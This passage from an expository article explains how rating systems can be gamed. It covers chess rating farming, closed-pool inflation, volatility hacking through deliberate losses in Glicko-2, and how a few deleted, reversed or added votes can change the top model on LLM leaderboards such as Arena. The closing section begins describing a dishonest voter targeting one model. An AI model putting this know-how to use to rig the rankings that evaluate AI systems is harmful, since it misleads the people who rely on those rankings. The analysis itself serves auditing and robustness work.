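Nobody wins all of a thousand games, so the realistic gain per game is lower. Sonas counted 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. At that success rate, the capped rule gives them an average of about 0.45 rating points a game, a small gain that does not shrink as their rating rises.

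#### Nakamura's state championships

Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships in September 2025. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), a Chess.com report, he won all 11 of his rated games, against players rated no higher than 2250. Each win earned him 0.8 points, which raised his rating from 2807 to 2816, matching his highest ever. The ordinary Elo formula would have given him at most 0.4 points a game, or 4.4 in total.

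Nakamura was trying to play enough games to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, not to gain points. The tournament decides who challenges the world champion, and one place goes to a player with a high rating who has played at least 40 rated games. Nakamura said openly that he was using minor tournaments to reach that number. In 2022, Ding Liren had already played 26 rated games in a month to meet an earlier minimum of 30.

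FIDE responded by removing the cap for players rated 2650 and above from 1 October 2025, which affected about 70 grandmasters. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, called the practice "farming". In *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), he acknowledged that Nakamura prompted the change but said FIDE then found at least five other players above 2650 who had regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024 and 2025. He argued that players rated 2500 to 2650 should keep the cap because they mostly compete in large open tournaments, where they can't avoid weak opponents.

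#### Objections and first results

The main statistical objection to the new rule is that it sets the expected score too high, whereas the cap set it too low. FIDE's table puts the expected score at 100% once the gap exceeds 735 points, so a player then gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a loss. From the results he counted, Sonas calculates that a typical elite player would score about 12.5 in 13 games against opponents in that range. With the cap, the expected score is about 12 and the player gains 5 points. Without it, the expected score is 13 and the player loses 5 points. The cap still applies below 2650, so a player just below that rating and a player just above it can have identical results but rating changes that differ by 10 points.

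Sonas did not strongly oppose the change, but he thought a cap of 500 or 600 points might have been better. Those caps correspond to expected scores of 96% and 98%, much closer to the 96.5% that strong players achieved, and they leave a small reward for a perfect result. His count favors the 500-point cap, though 199 games is a small sample for choosing between the two.

TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, reports further criticism from the former Polish champion Bartlomiej Macieja. He made a similar statistical point and complained that FIDE had published no analysis of the likely effects. Sutovsky confirmed that FIDE had run no simulations and said none were needed. Macieja also counted four versions of the rule in four years:

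- Until the end of 2021, the cap applied to every game.
- From January 2022, a player could benefit from it only once per tournament.
- From March 2024, it applied to every game again.
- From October 2025, it no longer applied to players rated 2650 and above.

The 2022 version had already limited farming by allowing only one game per tournament to earn the inflated reward. FIDE dropped that limit in 2024 as part of an effort to stop ratings from drifting downwards, which reopened the loophole.

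The grandmaster David Howell argued that farming had never been a serious problem and that the change would hurt professionals who depend on open tournaments. He proposed a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone qualifying for the Candidates by rating. That would have addressed Nakamura's reason for entering weak events, which was to meet the quota. FIDE's amendment left the quota unchanged, so he still had that reason.

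He did so almost at once. In October he won a tournament in Canada with five wins and a draw but lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). If all six opponents were more than 400 points below him, he would have lost only 0.2 points under the old rule. After the tournament he needed five more games to reach the quota. The new rule stopped players from gaining points by farming, as FIDE intended, but it also penalised a strong result.

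FIDE uses a different rule for rapid and blitz, the faster forms of chess. Since December 2024, the rule has excluded games between players 600 or more points apart if one of them is rated above 2600, so these games should not change the favourite's rating. Because of a programming error, the rule was not applied for months, and FIDE corrected the ratings only in September 2025. Two US-based grandmasters, Oleksandr Bortnyk and Daniel Naroditsky, lost points they thought they had earned. Sutovsky said that most of Bortnyk's recent gains in blitz came from hundreds of games against players nearly 1,000 points weaker. Bortnyk replied that he was just playing the tournaments available to him. Capped gains add up in the same way whether or not a player sets out to exploit them.

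The amendment does not affect points that players had already gained, and players who rarely play can keep these for a long time. Several top players want FIDE to reduce the ratings of inactive players. FIDE has surveyed the top 100 players and the top 50 women on how many games a year a player should have to play to count as active, according to its ratings commission's October 2025 report to the FIDE Council (FIDE, 2025).

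### Closed pools

In the plain Elo system, a game moves points from the loser to the winner and leaves the total unchanged. So if the players in a group play only each other, their average rating can rise only if points come in from outside. Newcomers bring points with their first ratings, and some federations add bonus points for unusually good results. Federations also adjust ratings directly, as FIDE did in March 2024 for about 350,000 players rated below 2000.

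A newcomer whose first rating is too high adds too many points to the pool, even if nobody loses on purpose. Under one common rule, a beginner who loses every early game is rated 400 points below the winners' average. Suppose the winners are rated 2000 and the beginner's later results justify only 1000. The beginner starts at 1600 and loses 600 points to the other players before reaching 1000. Ten such beginners add 6,000 points, or 150 for each of 40 regular players. Because the regulars' ratings are now higher, the next beginner also starts higher.

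These points tend to move up through the group, as beginners lose them to average players, who lose some of them to the best. If the members regularly played outsiders, they would lose more games than their ratings predicted, and the surplus would pass to the wider population. In an isolated group the surplus stays, and the best player's rating can become extraordinarily high on a national list that includes everyone else.

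The best-known example is Claude Bloodgood, who organised chess tournaments in prison while serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, a newsletter posted on the US Chess Federation's forum, gives his ratings from the federation's annual lists as 1873 in the late 1970s, 2386 in 1993, 2573 in 1995 and 2712 in 1996. Federation records show 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over about five years. Virginia players who had faced him told Grinberg that he played more like someone rated 1700.

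Sources differ on Bloodgood's peak rating. The Chessgames.com biography *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* gives 2702 and ranks him second in the United States in 1996. Some accounts give figures above 2750, which is possible because an annual list can miss a peak between editions.

The biography also says that he won over 91% of his games. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 91% settles about 400 points above the opposition. If the formula held in the prison and his rating had settled, his average opponent was rated about 2300, above the usual threshold for a master. That fits Grinberg's remark that several other inmates had master ratings. So the whole group's ratings were probably inflated, with Bloodgood's the highest. Thousands of wins over opponents who kept ordinary ratings would have raised his rating far more slowly.

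People still dispute whether he arranged this. The publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's page for *The Tactical Grob*, his book on a chess opening, describes the usual accusation that established prisoners lost to newcomers on purpose to give them high ratings, and the newcomers then lost the points back to the group. The synopsis rejects this explanation because so many players were involved. Having many players would make a conspiracy harder to organise, but it would not prevent inflation, since every overrated newcomer brings in more points.

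Bloodgood denied wrongdoing and blamed the way the federation ran its ratings. He is also said to have warned the federation about the inflation. The mechanism makes his defence plausible, because ratings in a closed pool can inflate without cheating. But he had once worked as a rating statistician for the Virginia Chess Federation, so he knew enough to exploit this. Neither innocent inflation nor deliberate exploitation explains the rise of more than 500 points by 1993, since Grinberg found no record of games between the late 1970s and that year.

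By 1996 his rating made him eligible for the US Championship, but the federation did not invite him, and it opened an investigation. Some of the prison tournaments had admitted outside players, but evidently too few to bring his rating back into line with ratings in the rest of the country. His rating was still 2639 when he died in 2001.

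## How uncertainty and volatility settings change the growth of a rating

In a plain Elo system every player has the same K-factor, so a win over an equal raises a beginner's rating as much as that of a veteran of 1,000 games. Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in 1995 to change this. Glicko gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. If a player has a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50, there is about a 95% chance that their true strength lies between 1400 and 1600. New players usually start with an RD of 350, which widens that range to 800 to 2200.

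### How the deviation sets the size of a step

For a single game, let $r$ be the player's rating, $S$ the result and $E$ the expected score, and let $q = \ln 10/400$, or about 0.00576. Glicko first calculates the new deviation and then uses it to change the rating:

$$\frac{1}{\text{RD}_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\text{RD}^2} + q^2 g^2 E(1-E), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r + q\,g\,\text{RD}_{\text{new}}^2\,(S - E)$$

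The factor $g$ reduces the weight of a game when the opponent's own rating is uncertain:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2\,\text{RD}_{\text{opp}}^2/\pi^2}}$$

It also multiplies the rating gap in the formula for $E$, which is otherwise the same as Elo's.

Suppose a player rated 1500 beats an opponent with the same rating and a deviation of 30. Then $g$ is 0.995 and $E$ is 0.5. If the winner is a newcomer with a deviation of 350, the deviation falls to 247 and the rating rises by 175 points. If the winner is an established player with a deviation of 50, the deviation falls to 49.5 and the rating rises by 7 points. The quantity $q\,\text{RD}_{\text{new}}^2$ acts as the K-factor, and is about 350 for the newcomer and 14 for the established player.

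Each game reduces the deviation, most when the result was hard to predict. As a player keeps beating the same kind of opponent, each win adds fewer points because it is less surprising, as under Elo, and because the falling deviation shrinks the step size. The table shows the points gained by winning every game against 1500-rated opponents with a deviation of 30, with an update after each game. The last column repeats the Elo figures for comparison.

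| Wins | Glicko, starting deviation 350 | Glicko, starting deviation 50 | Elo, $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 403 | 59 | 131 |
| 100 | about 620 | about 250 | 490 |
| 1,000 | about 830 | about 490 | 903 |

The new account gains nearly half of the points it earns over 1,000 wins in the first ten games. In the long run, each tenfold increase in wins adds about 200 points under Glicko, half the gain under Elo, because the rating deviation keeps falling.

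Glicko can also process several games together as one rating period, using the players' ratings from before the period for every game. Ten wins in one period raise the new account by 317 points, compared with 403 when the games are processed one at a time. No number of wins over 1500-rated opponents in a single period can raise it by more than 349. Frequent updates therefore help someone who wants a rating to rise quickly.

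### Idle time and new accounts

If the deviation only ever fell, a player who improved after 1,000 games would be stuck with an old rating. Glicko therefore adds some uncertainty for each period that passes:

$$\text{RD}_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\text{RD}^2 + c^2}$$

The constant $c$ sets how much a player's strength is assumed to drift in each period. If an organiser thinks an established player's deviation should take 100 idle periods to return from 50 to 350, $c$ has to be 34.6. After ten idle periods the deviation is then 120, and a win over an equal opponent adds 37 points instead of 7. Drift also adds uncertainty to active players' ratings. With the same $c$ and ten even games in every period, the deviation settles at about 57, so new results keep changing the rating. Some sites also set a minimum deviation directly. The chess site Lichess does this, and has lowered its minimum to make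 active players' ratings steadier, according to its blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*.

A new account is valuable to a manipulator mainly because the same ten wins raise its rating almost seven times as much as they raise an established account's. New accounts also let a manipulator exploit luck. About one in 32 average players wins the first five games by chance, and under the settings in the table that player's rating reaches 1834. An average player can therefore get a rating like this by opening many accounts and abandoning the unlucky ones.

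The factor $g$ gives only partial protection against staged games. An established player with a deviation of 50 gains 4.8 points for beating a brand-new account, compared with 7.0 for beating an established opponent, so fake newcomers are less useful for raising an old account's rating. But one new account still gains 162 points by beating another. Unlike plain Elo, Glicko also doesn't conserve points. When a newcomer gains 175 points by beating a 1500-rated player with a deviation of 30, the loser's rating falls by less than 2.

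### The starting deviation is a penalty in another form

The deviation has the same effect as regularisation in a batch fit. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025*, which describes the 2025 rating formulae of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, makes the connection explicit: the system starts from a normal distribution centred on the player's rating, with the rating deviation as its standard deviation, and combines it with the probabilities of the results. Taking the logarithm of that normal distribution produces a squared penalty on the distance from the old rating. In Bradley-Terry units its strength is

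$$\lambda = \left(\frac{173.7}{\text{RD}}\right)^2$$

A deviation of 350 corresponds to a weak penalty, $\lambda = 0.25$, and a deviation of 50 to a strong one, $\lambda = 12$. Many batch fits use $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to a deviation of about 174. A batch fit pulls every score towards the same fixed point, while Glicko centres the penalty on the new rating after every period. Glicko's penalty also strengthens as evidence accumulates and weakens when drift is added.

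These systems usually approximate the best-fitting rating instead of solving for it exactly. The method in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), tested on the federation's games, takes a single step of Newton's method from the old rating. Glicko's formula has the same form, which is why processing ten wins together gives a different rating from processing them one at a time. With a starting deviation of 350, an exact fit would raise the new account by about 463 points. One step from the old rating raises it by 317, and ten smaller steps raise it by 403.

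An organiser can reduce the value of new accounts by choosing a smaller starting deviation. *Paired comparisons for games of chance* (2023) reports that the online card game Duelyst II used 200. At that setting, the first win in the example above adds 86 points instead of 175. However, strong newcomers then take longer to reach the right level and beat more mismatched opponents in the meantime.

### TrueSkill and cautious displayed scores

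Microsoft developed TrueSkill for matchmaking on Xbox, where games often involve teams or many players at once. Like Glicko, it describes each player's skill by a mean and an uncertainty, and it increases the uncertainty slightly before each game. With the usual settings, a new player has a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33.

TrueSkill leaderboards traditionally show the mean minus three times the uncertainty, which is 0 for a newcomer. The player's true skill is very likely to be higher than this score, so a few lucky wins don't put anyone at the top. Subtracting three deviations from a Glicko rating gives a similarly cautious score. The lucky newcomer with five wins has a rating of 1834 and a deviation of 165, so the cautious score is 1339. An average player with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 50 scores 1350 and ranks higher.

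The disadvantage is that the displayed score can also rise just because a player plays more games. Suppose a TrueSkill newcomer wins once and then loses once against opponents with well-established ratings and a mean of 25. The newcomer's mean falls slightly to 24.7, but the uncertainty falls to 4.9 and the displayed score rises from 0 to about 10. If the player keeps winning half the games against such opponents, the mean stays near 25 while the displayed score climbs to between 22 and 23, where drift stops the uncertainty from falling further. Two equally good players can therefore have very different displayed scores if one has played more.

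Lichess instead requires a low deviation for a place on its leaderboards, which keeps out accounts with only a few games. The deviation grows during inactivity, so the cutoff also removes "peaksitters", players who reach a high rating and then stop playing to protect it. Among players who qualify, those with more games have no further advantage.

TrueSkill's rating changes have no upper limit, whereas the K-factor limits Elo's (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021, *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*). TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance in a game follows a normal distribution, which makes extreme results very unlikely, so a large upset causes a correspondingly large change.

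### Glicko-2's volatility

Glicko adds the same drift to every player with a given deviation. Glicko-2 instead gives each player a volatility, $\sigma$, which rises when results are erratic and falls when they are consistent. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of test problems graded by difficulty, sets out the calculation for each rating period. The system estimates improvement from the results, updates the volatility, and then uses the new volatility to update the deviation and rating.

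Write $\phi$ for the deviation in Bradley-Terry units, $\Delta$ for the change in rating that the period's results suggest by themselves, and $v$ for the variance of that estimate. The volatility rises only if

$$\Delta^2 > \phi^2 + v + \sigma^2$$

The right-hand side is approximately the value of $\Delta^2$ to expect if the player's strength is varying as the system predicts. Suppose a player with a deviation of 50 and the usual starting volatility of 0.06 plays 15 games in a period against equally rated opponents who also have deviations of 50. Ten or more wins or ten or more losses raise the volatility, while six to nine wins lower it. A volatility of 0.06 is equivalent to about 10 Elo points of drift per period.

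*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) justifies this feature on the grounds that players sometimes improve suddenly. A run of surprisingly good results may be the first sign, and a system that treats it as noise takes too long to catch up. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) makes a similar point about measuring children's cognitive development, where models with a fixed rate of change can miss abrupt gains. If a junior returns from a summer of training 200 points stronger, Glicko-2 serves both the junior and their opponents better than a system with little drift, because the opponents would otherwise lose points to an underrated player.

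### Losing now to gain more later

The update treats deliberate losses the same way as real changes in skill, so in a system with volatility, a player can lose on purpose to make later wins count for more. In *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, Bodwin and Zhang (2022) call this "volatility hacking" and describe how players used it in Pokémon GO, whose ranked league uses a version of Glicko-2. The players first lost many games, until the matchmaker gave them opponents weak enough to beat at will. They then alternated wins and losses, which kept their ratings roughly level while their volatility grew. Finally, they played to win, and their ratings rose well above where they had started.

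Ebtekar, who posts on the competitive programming site Codeforces as EbTech, measured how much a top player might gain in a simulation with Liu. They took the contest history of "tourist", one of the strongest competitive programmers, and calculated his rating with the formula of TopCoder, an older programming site that also tracks volatility. The strategy had three phases:

- For the first 45 rounds, tourist's results were the real ones.
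- For the next 45, he finished last on purpose whenever his rating was above 2975 and otherwise kept his real results.
- For the final 15, he had his real results again.

Honest play throughout gave him a rating of 3284. The strategy gave him 3807, 523 points more, even though its results were worse than his real ones in some rounds and better in none.

The simulation is strong evidence about TopCoder's formula, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this on TopCoder. It used old Codeforces contests and assumed that a leading competitor would be willing to sometimes finish last in public over up to 45 rounds. TopCoder also limits how far one contest can move a rating, and lowers the limit as players gain experience. The strategy worked anyway, because the limit doesn't stop a player from losing some contests to make later rating changes larger.

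### Does it work with Glicko-2's recommended settings?

The exploit's success in Glicko-2 depends mostly on two settings. The first is the number of games in a rating period. The documentation of glicko2.js, a software library, quotes Glickman's advice that players should average at least 10 to 15 games per period. The second is $\tau$, a constant that limits how quickly volatility can change. According to comments in another implementation, gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, Glickman recommends values from 0.3 to 1.2, and smaller values prevent very improbable results from causing enormous rating changes. Duelyst II set $\tau$ to 0.5.

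With periods of this length, alternating single wins and losses lowers the volatility, because the results within a period nearly cancel. To raise the volatility, a manipulator has to win nearly every game in one period and lose nearly every game in the next.

The published formulas let us calculate how much alternating wins and losses raises a player's volatility. Suppose a player starts with a deviation of 50 and a volatility of 0.06, alternates periods of 15 wins with periods of 15 losses, and is always matched with equally rated opponents who have deviations of 50. With $\tau = 0.5$, the first period raises the volatility by only 0.7%, and it takes roughly 40 periods, or 600 games, to reach 0.10. With $\tau = 0.3$, it takes more than 100 periods. With $\tau = 1.2$, the volatility passes 0.10 after seven periods and reaches about 0.40 after ten, or 150 games. In that tenth period, 15 straight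 wins or losses move the rating by about 160 points. The same results would move it by about 38 points for someone who has played steadily and kept a volatility of 0.06.

The recommended settings therefore slow the exploit but do not prevent it. At the lower end of the range for $\tau$, the exploit takes so many deliberate losses that few people would bother, but at the upper end it is practical for a determined player who can reliably beat the available opponents. The growth accelerates because a higher volatility makes the next increase larger, so capping volatility would help even if $\tau$ were large.

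Shorter periods make the exploit much slower. With $\tau = 0.5$ and five games per period, five straight wins over equally rated opponents raise a volatility of 0.06 by only 0.09%. If Pokémon GO updated its ratings after short runs of games, it probably used much looser settings than these or a different formula for volatility. Bodwin and Zhang explain how the exploit worked in Pokémon GO, but their account isn't evidence that every game using Glicko-2 is equally exposed.

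When ratings are updated after every game, volatility barely changes from one game to the next. With $\tau = 0.5$, no single result can raise a volatility of 0.06 by more than about 0.02%, and a win or loss against an equally rated opponent always lowers it slightly. Small increases can still add up over thousands of games. The Online-Go Server updates ratings after every game, and a user reported in the forum discussion *Bot's rank fluctuations* that the volatility of bots there seemed to level off at around 0.15, two and a half times the usual starting value.

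Lichess also rates games one at a time. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* criticises this and argues that proper rating periods would limit abuse, because the rating of someone who loses on purpose would recover quickly and do less damage to opponents. This would help, but a volatility farmer would benefit from the same quick recovery. Lichess's method loses most of the ability to detect sudden improvement, but it leaves little volatility to farm.

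Honest games bring a farmed rating back down, as under Elo, and the high volatility speeds the fall. Removing accounts from the leaderboard when their deviation grows too large also gives players less reason to stop playing at their peak rating.

### Elo-MMR's answer

Ebtekar and Liu designed Elo-MMR so that players gain nothing by losing deliberately, while erratic players' ratings can still move faster. It rates players in contests with many participants, such as programming competitions. It first estimates how well each player performed in the contest, based on whom they beat and who beat them, then combines this estimate with the player's earlier performances to get a new rating.

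Their Theorem 5.5 states that placing higher in any past contest would never have lowered a player's current rating. In the proof, a higher place turns losses into ties or wins, which raises the estimated performance in that contest and therefore the rating after it. The higher rating slightly raises the performance estimate in the next contest, and the same argument applies to every later one.

The argument works for Elo-MMR because the stored weight of each past performance depends on which contests the player entered and when, not on the results. It fails for Glicko-2 and TopCoder, where bad results can increase the weight of later ones. Elo-MMR also takes larger steps for erratic players, but it does so because its rating is a kind of average in which performances far from the current rating have limited pull. Widely scattered past performances hold the rating in place less firmly, so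 a new result moves it further. Even then, making any one of those performances worse can't raise the average.

Theorem 5.7 limits the effect of a single contest. Elo-MMR stores part of its belief about a player as a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\beta_0$, and keeps recent performances separately. If $\beta_t$ is the typical size of the random variation in performance in contest $t$, even an infinitely good or bad performance can change the rating by at most

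$$\frac{\pi \beta_0^2}{\sqrt{3}\,\beta_t}$$

With $\beta_0 = 100$ and $\beta_t = 200$, the limit is 91 points. For a player with a consistent record, the largest possible change can be much smaller. The theorem also gives a lower bound on this largest change, which is 34 points in this example if the separately stored performances have as much total weight as the normal distribution.

Removing the incentive to lose did not make predictions worse. Ebtekar and Liu tested Elo-MMR on more than 1,000 Codeforces contests and about 2,000 TopCoder contests, excluding players with fewer than five contests from the accuracy figures. On TopCoder data, Elo-MMR correctly predicted which of two players would finish higher 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for TopCoder's own formula. On Codeforces data, the two scored 78.6% and 78.5%. These margins are small, and the test did not include Glicko-2 or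 two-player games, so it doesn't refute Glickman's case for volatility. But it suggests that a rating system can allow for erratic players without rewarding deliberate losses.

Theorem 5.5 assumes that the contests each player enters and everyone else's ratings and relative rankings stay fixed. It therefore doesn't cover a player who skips contests that look unfavourable, friends who agree to lose, or someone who abandons a poor account and opens another. The proof also requires the system to compare each player with the same field. Ebtekar and Liu suggest speeding up very large contests by comparing each player only with the opponents closest in rating, but warn against this where the guarantee must hold exactly.

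Bodwin and Zhang study how a player's choice of opponents affects an Elo rating. An underrated player gains the most points per game, on average, against an accurately rated opponent halfway between the player's current rating and true strength. With $K = 32$, a player rated 1500 whose true strength is 1700 gains an average of 9.0 points per game against a 1600-rated opponent but only 3.1 against a 2000-rated one. An overrated player can lose points more slowly by choosing opponents far from the halfway point. A player who switches between the two approaches as luck leaves them underrated or overrated can keep a higher average rating than one who accepts every opponent.

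They prove that no rating system of the simple kind they study can both make players indifferent among all opponents and describe an unlimited ladder of skill, in which each player usually beats the one below. But a system can make players indifferent among reasonably close opponents. Sonas, who analysed FIDE's 400-point rule, proposed one that does this by making the expected score a linear function of the rating gap. Within the range where the function is linear, the opponent's rating cancels out of the average gain, which depends only on how far the player's rating is from their true strength. Players can still gain by choosing opponents outside that range.

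## How a few false votes move a leaderboard

When a leaderboard fits all its votes together, a vote's effect depends on the other votes, not on a K-factor or rating deviation that a voter could exploit. Very few votes may decide which of two models ranks higher. Some researchers search for the smallest change to a finished set of votes that reorders the models. Others simulate a dishonest voter, who can only add votes and does not choose which models appear.

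### Predicting the effect of one vote

The direct way to measure a vote's effect is to delete it and fit the scores again. This is quick for one vote, but there are 1.65 billion ways to delete two votes from a set of 57,477. An influence function avoids most of this work by using a single fit to predict how far adding or deleting a given vote would move the scores.

The prediction combines two quantities. One is the vote's gradient, $y - p$, which measures how strongly the vote pulls on the scores. Here $y$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p$ is that model's fitted chance of winning. If the first model has a 95% chance of winning, the gradient is only 0.05 when it wins but −0.95 when it loses.

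The other quantity is the curvature of the fit, which measures how strongly all the votes resist a change in the scores. For two models compared $n$ times, it is $n\,p\,(1-p)$. Dividing the pull by the curvature gives the predicted shift. After 1,000 evenly split comparisons the curvature is 250, so one more win adds $0.5/250 = 0.002$ units to the lead. This is 0.35 Elo points, the same as an exact refit gives.

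With many models, the curvature becomes the Fisher information matrix $H$, the weighted version of the comparison graph, and dividing becomes multiplying by its inverse:

$$\Delta s \approx (y - p)\,H^{-1}x$$

Here $\Delta s$ lists the changes in all the scores, and $x$ has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and a 0 for every other model. One model's score stays fixed because $H$ would otherwise have no inverse. The formula gives the effect of adding a vote, and deleting a vote has the opposite sign. Reversing a vote deletes the old result and adds the new one, so the total pull is always 1, however surprising the original result was.

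The prediction is a straight-line approximation and is least accurate for models with few votes. Suppose models A and B have played ten games against each other and won five each. The predicted increase in A's lead from deleting one of its losses is $0.5/2.5 = 0.200$, but the exact increase is $\ln(5/4)$, or 0.223. The error arises because deleting a game also reduces the curvature. Oyarhoseini and colleagues correct for this with one step of Newton's method, which divides the prediction by 1 minus the vote's share of the curvature. That share is 0.1 here, so the corrected prediction is $0.200/0.9 = 0.222$.

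### Which votes matter most

Consider a large leaderboard on which A and B are close rivals, each with 3,000 comparisons and a curvature of about 600. The formula then gives roughly these changes in the gap between them:

| Vote | Effect of deleting it | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected win over a much weaker model | 0.01 Elo points | 0.29 |
| A's surprising loss to the same model | 0.28 | 0.29 |
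| B's win over A | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Deleting an upset between one rival and a third competitor has almost as much effect as deleting a direct meeting of the two rivals. The upset has nearly twice the pull on a score, but it moves only one rival's score, while the direct meeting moves both in opposite directions. If votes are reversed instead of deleted, direct meetings have the most effect. A vote also matters more when one of the rivals has few comparisons, because the curvature for that rival's score is smaller and each vote moves the score further.

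A few votes can reorder models whose scores are close. In this example, deleting four votes is enough to close a gap of 1 Elo point, while closing a gap of 20 points takes about 70 deletions. The standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so a 1-point lead was not good evidence that one model was better even before the deletions.

### How few changes alter the top place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use influence functions to predict how much deleting each vote would change the gap between two models. They delete the most influential votes and refit the scores to check whether the order changes. Testing first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

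In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two votes changed the top model. GPT-4-0125-preview led, with GPT-4-1106-preview just behind. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost one comparison to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Without those two losses, it came first. It had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of data does not explain the change. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

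Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the search to reversals and additions, limiting the changes to 5% of each data set. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the top model or competitor. In the last column, the search could choose both the pair and the winner.

| Data | Comparisons | Deletions (Huang) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini) | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
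| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, LLM as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

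On the human Arena votes, nine added votes were enough even when the search could choose only which models to compare and each result was the one the current scores predicted. That change requires no false votes, because a few extra wins for the second model over opponents it is already expected to beat can close a very small gap.

The counts are upper limits, because a successful refit shows that a set of changes is large enough but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The two teams can therefore report different numbers of deletions for the same votes, and the lower number is closer to the true minimum.

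"None found" has a similar weakness. When two models are tied, the fit gives each a 50% chance of beating the other. Adding a win for the challenger over the leader raises the challenger's actual wins by one and its expected wins by half, so the net pull is half a win. Reversing one of the leader's wins over the challenger adds a full win without adding a game, so the net pull is one win. Adding two wins for the challenger, or deleting two of the leader's wins over it, therefore has the same net pull as one reversal.

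On MT-Bench, changing the leader took twice as many deletions as reversals, which suggests that most of those votes were direct comparisons of the top two models. If so, adding 92 wins for the second model over the first would also change the leader, and the 5% limit allowed 167 additions. The reported resistance to added votes therefore probably reflects how the search picked which votes to add, though it may be real against a voter who cannot choose the winner.

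### Why MT-Bench looks sturdier

Changing the top-ranked model on MT-Bench requires deleting 2.7% of its comparisons, compared with 0.003% of the human votes in Arena. MT-Bench uses 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and expert judges make its ranking more robust.

Other explanations also fit. MT-Bench has only six models, so a near-tie at the top is less likely. Its LLM-judged version took 40 deletions out of 2,400, or 1.7%, which is also a far larger share than any Arena data set needed, so expert judges can't be the whole explanation. Percentages also make small data sets look more robust. The 2.2% of matches that must be removed from the tennis ranking is only six matches.

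On a large leaderboard, deleting a small percentage of the comparisons can overturn even a statistically significant lead. In the earlier example with 3,000 comparisons per model, a lead of two standard errors is 20 Elo points and takes about 70 deletions to remove. With four times as many comparisons, two standard errors are only 10 points, but each deletion has a quarter of the effect, so removing such a lead takes about 140 deletions, which is half the percentage of the data. The fact that a tiny percentage of deletions can overturn a lead is therefore not enough to show that a leaderboard is badly run.

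### Separated confidence intervals

Two nearly tied models can swap places even when there is no good reason to believe either order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. They chose a boundary in each ranking and required the lower model to rise until its whole 95% confidence interval lay above that of the model it overtook. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

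At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the human Arena votes, the number of reversals needed rose from 1 to 12, deletions from 2 to 19, and additions with a chosen winner from 2 to 26. Between second and third place on MT-Bench, reversals rose from 7 to 33. The increase varies widely, and some searches found no solution within the 5% limit. None of these boundaries involved the top place, so the 13-fold increase in additions should not be applied to the three reversals that change Arena's leader.

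Huang and colleagues applied a rule that Arena has used for its displayed ranks, in which a model ranks below another only if the other's interval lies entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place, and changing that group on Arena took 29 deletions instead of 2. But on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, it took 25 instead of 61, because the group changes whenever one more model joins it. Intervals make a ranking more stable only if readers treat overlapping models as tied.

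### Fragility is not evidence of fraud

These searches look for the worst case, and nobody running an honest leaderboard would delete exactly the two votes that keep the leader in front. Huang and colleagues also tested ordinary losses of data by deleting 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each data set. The leader stayed first in every trial on every data set except the human Arena votes, where it stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials. When they deleted only 0.1% of the votes, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

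Huang and colleagues present their test as a way to check a finished analysis without assuming bad intent. The influence calculation would be the same whether the two decisive losses came from carelessness, unusual taste or a deliberate attempt to lower GPT-4's rank. They also asked another model, GPT-5.1, to examine the two votes, and it judged both unlike what a typical user would prefer. This makes the votes worth inspecting, but removing votes because they are surprising would bias every leaderboard towards its current order.

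The ranking as a whole is much harder to disturb than any one place in it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Reversing the 30 most damaging votes they found in the human Arena data lowered it to about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Random changes had almost no effect.

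A reader can therefore rely on the ranking to find a roughly good model even when first place depends on two votes, but that first place is too unreliable for a company to advertise.

### Voting only when the target appears

An outsider can't delete or reverse votes, so simulated attacks are a better guide to what a dishonest voter could do. The voter wants to move one model, the target, up or down the leaderboard. Arena picks the pair and hides the models' names, but a determined voter can often identify the models.

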